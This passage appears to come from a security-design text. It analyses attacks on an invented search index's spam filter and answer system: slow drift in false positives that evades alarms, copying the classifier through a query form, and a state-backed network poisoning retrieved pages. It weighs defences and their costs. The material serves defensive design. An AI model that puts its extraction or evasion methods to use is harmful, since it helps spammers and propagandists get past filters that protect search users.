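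An attacker can also avoid an alarm by raising the false positive rate slowly. Suppose the operator investigates any rise of more than 0.1 percentage points from one day to the next. An attacker who raises the rate by 0.03 points a day would take it from 1% to 1.9% in a month without triggering an investigation. At that level, the invented index's filter does about as much harm as good. The operator should therefore also run each new filter on a fixed set of pages from several months ago.

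### What a query limit buys

Suppose the operator of the invented index offers site owners a form that tells them whether the spam filter would flag a draft. The form helps honest publishers avoid wrong tags, but a spammer can use it to copy the filter. The copy takes 50,000 queries, and each account may send 100 a day. One account would need 500 days, while 50 accounts need only 10. The number of accounts is:

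accounts = queries / (daily limit × days)

The limit makes a spammer pay for accounts but does not keep the spammer out. In the table, a cheap account costs $2 and one that requires proof of identity costs $20.

| Daily limit | Time taken | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 10 days | 50 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 20 queries | 10 days | 250 | $500 | $5,000 |
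| 100 queries | 90 days | 6 | $12 | $120 |
| 20 queries | 90 days | 28 | $56 | $560 |

The spray seller has $500 and three months. Only the strict limit combined with identity checks would raise the seller's costs above that budget, to $560. Under that limit, an honest shop with 60 product pages would need three days to check them all, and some small publishers would refuse to send identity documents. A seller could also avoid the form by publishing test pages and seeing which ones appear in the results.

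An attack would also take less effort if the form showed the filter's scores. The attacker could then copy a 10,000-word filter with 10,001 queries, which 50 accounts could send in about two days. The operator loses nothing by hiding the scores, and honest owners lose little, because they mainly need to know whether their page will pass.

A delay before each answer would hinder someone copying the classifier much less than someone improving a single draft step by step. An attacker who is copying can send all the queries without waiting for answers, and so loses only one day to a one-day delay. Someone improving a draft has to wait at every step, since each step depends on the last answer. The delay would also annoy every honest site owner who wants to fix a page today.

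The best choice for the invented index is probably to hide the scores, require proof of identity and keep the limit at 100. That makes copying more expensive without making the form useless. A patient seller can still make a copy for $120, so the operator shouldn't count on secrecy when it tests the filter. Cutting the limit to 20 would add little protection, and the money is better spent on finding and removing spam faster.

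### What to buy first

Against an affiliate spammer, the operator should first speed up removal on profitable queries, because this attacker has to make money. At $1 a page and a success rate of one in 50, the spammer breaks even when a successful page survives for just over three days. The remaining risk comes from more skilled spammers, since one who succeeds with one page in ten could spend $3 a page without losing money, even if successful pages last only two days. A sensible second step would be to limit training pages per domain, which also raises the spammer's costs.

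A rival firm may be willing to lose money if a competitor loses more, so removing the rival's own pages faster does not stop false reports or hostile links. The operator should start by having a person review any page with a long, clean record before the engine hides it, and by checking daily that such pages still appear for their usual queries. Waiting for review would keep a hacked page visible for longer, so the engine should hide a page immediately when an automated test finds malware. Some risk remains, because the rival can hire someone anonymous to carry out the attack, and an honest page may lose several hours of visitors before a reviewer restores it.

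A state-backed network may not need to earn anything, so making pages or accounts more expensive will achieve much less. It can run a hundred sites, wait for years and perhaps recruit an employee. The operator should first limit how much any one publisher can influence an answer, by answering from each page separately, grouping sites that appear to share an owner and giving each group one vote. Suppose seven of ten retrieved pages come from the network and make a false claim, two come from honest reporters who contradict it, and one doesn't address it. The false claim wins 7 to 2 if each page gets a vote, but loses 2 to 1 if each group does.

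If only one group covers a claim, the system should name that source instead of presenting the claim as fact. This would sometimes be unfair to a local newspaper with a genuine exclusive, though readers could still follow the link. To guard against a recruited employee, the operator can require two people to approve each release of the index.

These measures would still fail if the network hid the connections between its sites well enough to pass as seven independent publishers. The operator may have no affordable protection against that, especially on subjects that few honest sites cover. It should record the risk as accepted, name the person who accepted it and set a date to review it.
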